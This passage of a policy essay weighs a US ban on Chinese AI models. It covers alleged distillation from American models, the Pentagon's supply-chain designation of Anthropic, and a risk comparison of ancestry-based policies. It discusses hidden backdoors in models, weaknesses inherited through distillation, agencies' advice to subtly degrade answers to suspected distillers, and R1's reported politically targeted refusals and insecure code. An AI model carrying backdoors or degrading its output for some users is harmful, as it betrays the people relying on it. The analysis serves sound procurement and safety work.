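China's government opposes the DeepSeek ban on other grounds. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as objecting that the US overstretches the concept of national security. The commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and said national security was a pretext. Neither statement addresses what might be in the weights. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the Global Times that the ban would substantially raise American agencies' costs but do little to stop the spread of Chinese models, because anyone can download and run them. Ma may be right about the spread, but that doesn't show whether the models are safe.

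### Chinese models with American teachers

In a joint advisory on distillation from September 2026, three US agencies describe a large amount of American ancestry in Chinese models (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accuse six companies of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms, and call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the collection.

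The table combines their allegations with the account in Stan (2026), *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Chinese developer | Models that the data went into | American teachers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | R1 and V3 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | GPT-4o |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Claude models and GPT-5 |
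| MiniMax | M2 | Claude and Gemini models |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude and GPT models |
| Z.AI | Z.AI's models | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies' details are not reliable enough to serve as a lineage record. They say that DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of teacher models includes GPT-5 (released in August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released in September 2025). Neither could have been used to train the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025; at most, they were used to train later updates. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI publishes for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have used it without evading any restrictions.

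DeepSeek said in its paper on R1 that OpenAI's answers had reached V3's base by accident, through ordinary web pages, whereas the agencies allege an organised campaign. V3 has some American ancestry under both accounts, which differ mainly on how much and on whose initiative.

If a model's ancestors include the models whose outputs it was trained on, Kimi K3 is partly descended from Claude. This would reassure few supporters of a ban, since Moonshot's staff chose the data, ran the training and decided what to release. The supporters' objection must therefore be to who controlled the training rather than to where the training text came from.

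That position is coherent, but it also applies in the other direction. An American company that trains Llama on R1's answers also chooses the data and runs the training, so by the same reasoning its model is American. Section 1532 probably treats it that way, but Homeland Security's phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" may still cover it. An official who wants to count R1's text against the Llama model, while ignoring Claude's text in Kimi K3, needs a further reason to think Chinese models' text is more dangerous. Political slant could be one, but a buyer can check for that by examining the training text or testing the finished model.

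The agencies also recommend that American developers "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of distillation, to make it less rewarding. The advice is meant to protect the developers' work, and the agencies don't suggest planting backdoors. But if a developer follows it, slightly worse answers could end up in the training data of a Chinese model and then affect an American product built on that model. Airbnb, for instance, runs customised versions of Qwen. The defect would have originated in an American model, but an investigator who relied on the label "Chinese" would look for the cause in the wrong place.

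Angell and colleagues found that training a model on another model's harmless answers makes the two more likely to share weaknesses. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3's training, a company that has Claude write its code and Kimi K3 check it can't assume the check is independent just because one model is American and the other Chinese.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The US government has also treated an American model as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its contract limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

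One was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law behind the DeepSeek order. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1 on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The act defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt or control how it works. The definition doesn't mention nationality.

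The majority relied mainly on Anthropic's control over its model. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Anthropic argued that the act is about hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the ruling.

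CCIA, a technology industry association, criticizes the decision, as did the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson. Henderson read the act as covering deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits on its product becomes a risk if the Pentagon finds those limits unreasonable. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements at the time also point to different threats.

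In August, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had reached the opposite result about the other law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and calling it an "empty invocation of national security". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

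For now, a model can be a supply-chain risk under US law without any foreign connection. If the test is control, a buyer should find out who set the model's refusals, who can change the model after purchase, and whether that party accepts the buyer's intended use. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights and can change the model it serves, but DeepSeek can't change a copy of R1 that someone has already downloaded. The downloaded Chinese model therefore gives the buyer more control over changes than the American service does.

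Like Anthropic's limits, R1's refusal to write code for Falun Gong is a restriction that a developer trained into a model, and it stops the model from doing what its user asks. The main difference is that Anthropic put its two limits in its contract, so the Pentagon could negotiate over them, plan around them or buy something else, while DeepSeek's customers had to discover the refusal by testing. This difference matters under Henderson's reading of the act but matters little under the majority's.

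The government has also been more relaxed about tools when the developer was American. Wiley Connect reports that in the California case, the government's lawyers accepted that a contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write software for one of the Pentagon's national security systems. Read literally, Homeland Security's order would bar a contractor from using DeepSeek in the same way, even to write an accounting program. The lawyers were interpreting a different law, so the two positions don't strictly conflict. But if the concern is that a model might write flawed code, it is strange to leave one model's code unrestricted and restrict another's very broadly without testing the code from either.

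### What it costs to exclude Chinese models

Open-weight models from China are better than American ones, but the gap has recently narrowed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open model's score on a combined benchmark index and found the date on which a public closed model first reached it. These are the results for December 3, 2026:

| Model | Developer's country | Weights available | Score | Days behind the closed frontier |
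| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | US | No | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Yes | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | US | Yes | 323 | 177 |

By this measure, a buyer who wants open weights and excludes Chinese models falls 84 days behind. Amazon had released Ergo's weights only two days earlier, so the lag would have been longer in November. It was also long for most of the previous two years. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026, all of them Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss.

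The estimate depends on one index. In CAISI's tests, which included private benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was much further behind than its developer's figures indicated. If other Chinese models also look better on public benchmarks than on private ones, excluding them means giving up less than three months of progress.

A buyer who is happy to rent a closed American model loses no capability by excluding Chinese ones. The drawbacks include a higher price and dependence on the developer's servers. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on another index, at 60% of the price. For many jobs three points hardly matter. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 able to do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue.

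Many American companies would have to switch. According to CNBC figures that Zhang cites, Chinese models have handled more than 30% of the tokens that US companies use through OpenRouter, a service for choosing among models, every week since early February 2026, and as much as 46%. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so the share among all American companies is probably lower. The cost of switching also varies within a company, as DoorDash's estimates for the Chinese models it uses showed.

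These costs can be set against the worked example. Suppose a company spends $600,000 a year on a model descended from parent A, and that a closed model descended from B would cost $1 million. Switching costs $400,000 a year and lowers the chance of a hidden backdoor by 0.135 percentage points. Even if every hidden backdoor were certain to cause harm within the year, switching would pay for itself only if the harm came to about $300 million:

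$400,000 / 0.00135 ≈ $296 million.

A holiday-rental site is unlikely to lose that much through its support assistant. A defence ministry could easily lose more, and some of its losses would be in lives. With the 0.67% risk from the hardened backdoor, the break-even point falls to about $61 million, and a larger difference between the parents would lower it further. So the Pentagon can reasonably avoid a model that Airbnb keeps, even if both agree on the facts. For the same reason, the case for banning Chinese models from weapons systems doesn't automatically extend to every federal website.

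### Four policies compared

A buyer or regulator can ignore ancestry, require suppliers to disclose it, use it to decide which products get extra tests, or ban products because of it. The table shows how each policy affects the risk from a product descended from parent A. It assumes that under a ban the buyer switches to a tested product descended from B.

| Policy | Risk after testing | Main benefit | Main weakness |
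| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore ancestry | 0.15% | No paperwork, and suppliers have no reason to hide anything | Nobody can trace affected products when someone finds a backdoor |
| Disclose ancestry | 0.15% at first, lower if buyers act on it | Buyers can trace affected products and choose their own tests | Does nothing if nobody reads the record |
| Extra tests for some ancestors | 0.075% if the extra tests catch half of what is left, 0.015% if they catch 90% | Keeps useful models available and covers ordinary faults too | Depends on tests that may miss a skilled attacker's work |
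| Ban some ancestors | 0.015% | Works even when no test does | Loses good models, and leaves the replacement's risks alone |

Extra testing matches a ban only if the additional tests catch 90% of the backdoors that the standard test missed. Existing scanners are not reliable enough for a buyer to assume that. A ban therefore has an advantage against deliberate, well-hidden backdoors, provided that the replacement parent is much less likely to contain one. If the two parents are equally likely to contain a backdoor, a ban does not reduce the risk, but extra testing still does.

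Testing is better than a ban for faults that tests can detect. A buyer who learns that a product descends from R1 can test it for hijacking, for refusals in both Chinese and English, and for insecure code when the customer is in Tibet. If the product passes, the buyer has some reason to trust it on those points, but under a ban those results would make no difference.

Bans and extra tests both depend on honest records. Suppose that one in ten of the products sold as descendants of B really descends from A. The average risk under the ban is then

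0.9 × 0.015% + 0.1 × 0.15% = 0.0285%,

nearly twice what the regulator expected. Mislabelled products would escape extra tests in the same way, but suppliers would have less reason to mislabel them, since an honest answer would cost them some time and not the whole contract. Weight comparisons could catch some of the false labels.

The policies can also be combined, and the other two depend on disclosure. The harder choice is what should trigger the extra tests or the ban. A particular checkpoint with a known weakness is a good trigger, because the evidence applies to those weights and any model derived from them. An undeclared base model is also a reasonable trigger, since the buyer can't look up what others have found about it. A developer's nationality is a much vaguer trigger. It makes most sense where a hostile state would have a strong motive to attack, the damage would be very large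 and the buyer has a good alternative. These conditions are more likely to hold for a weapons system than for a customer-service chatbot.
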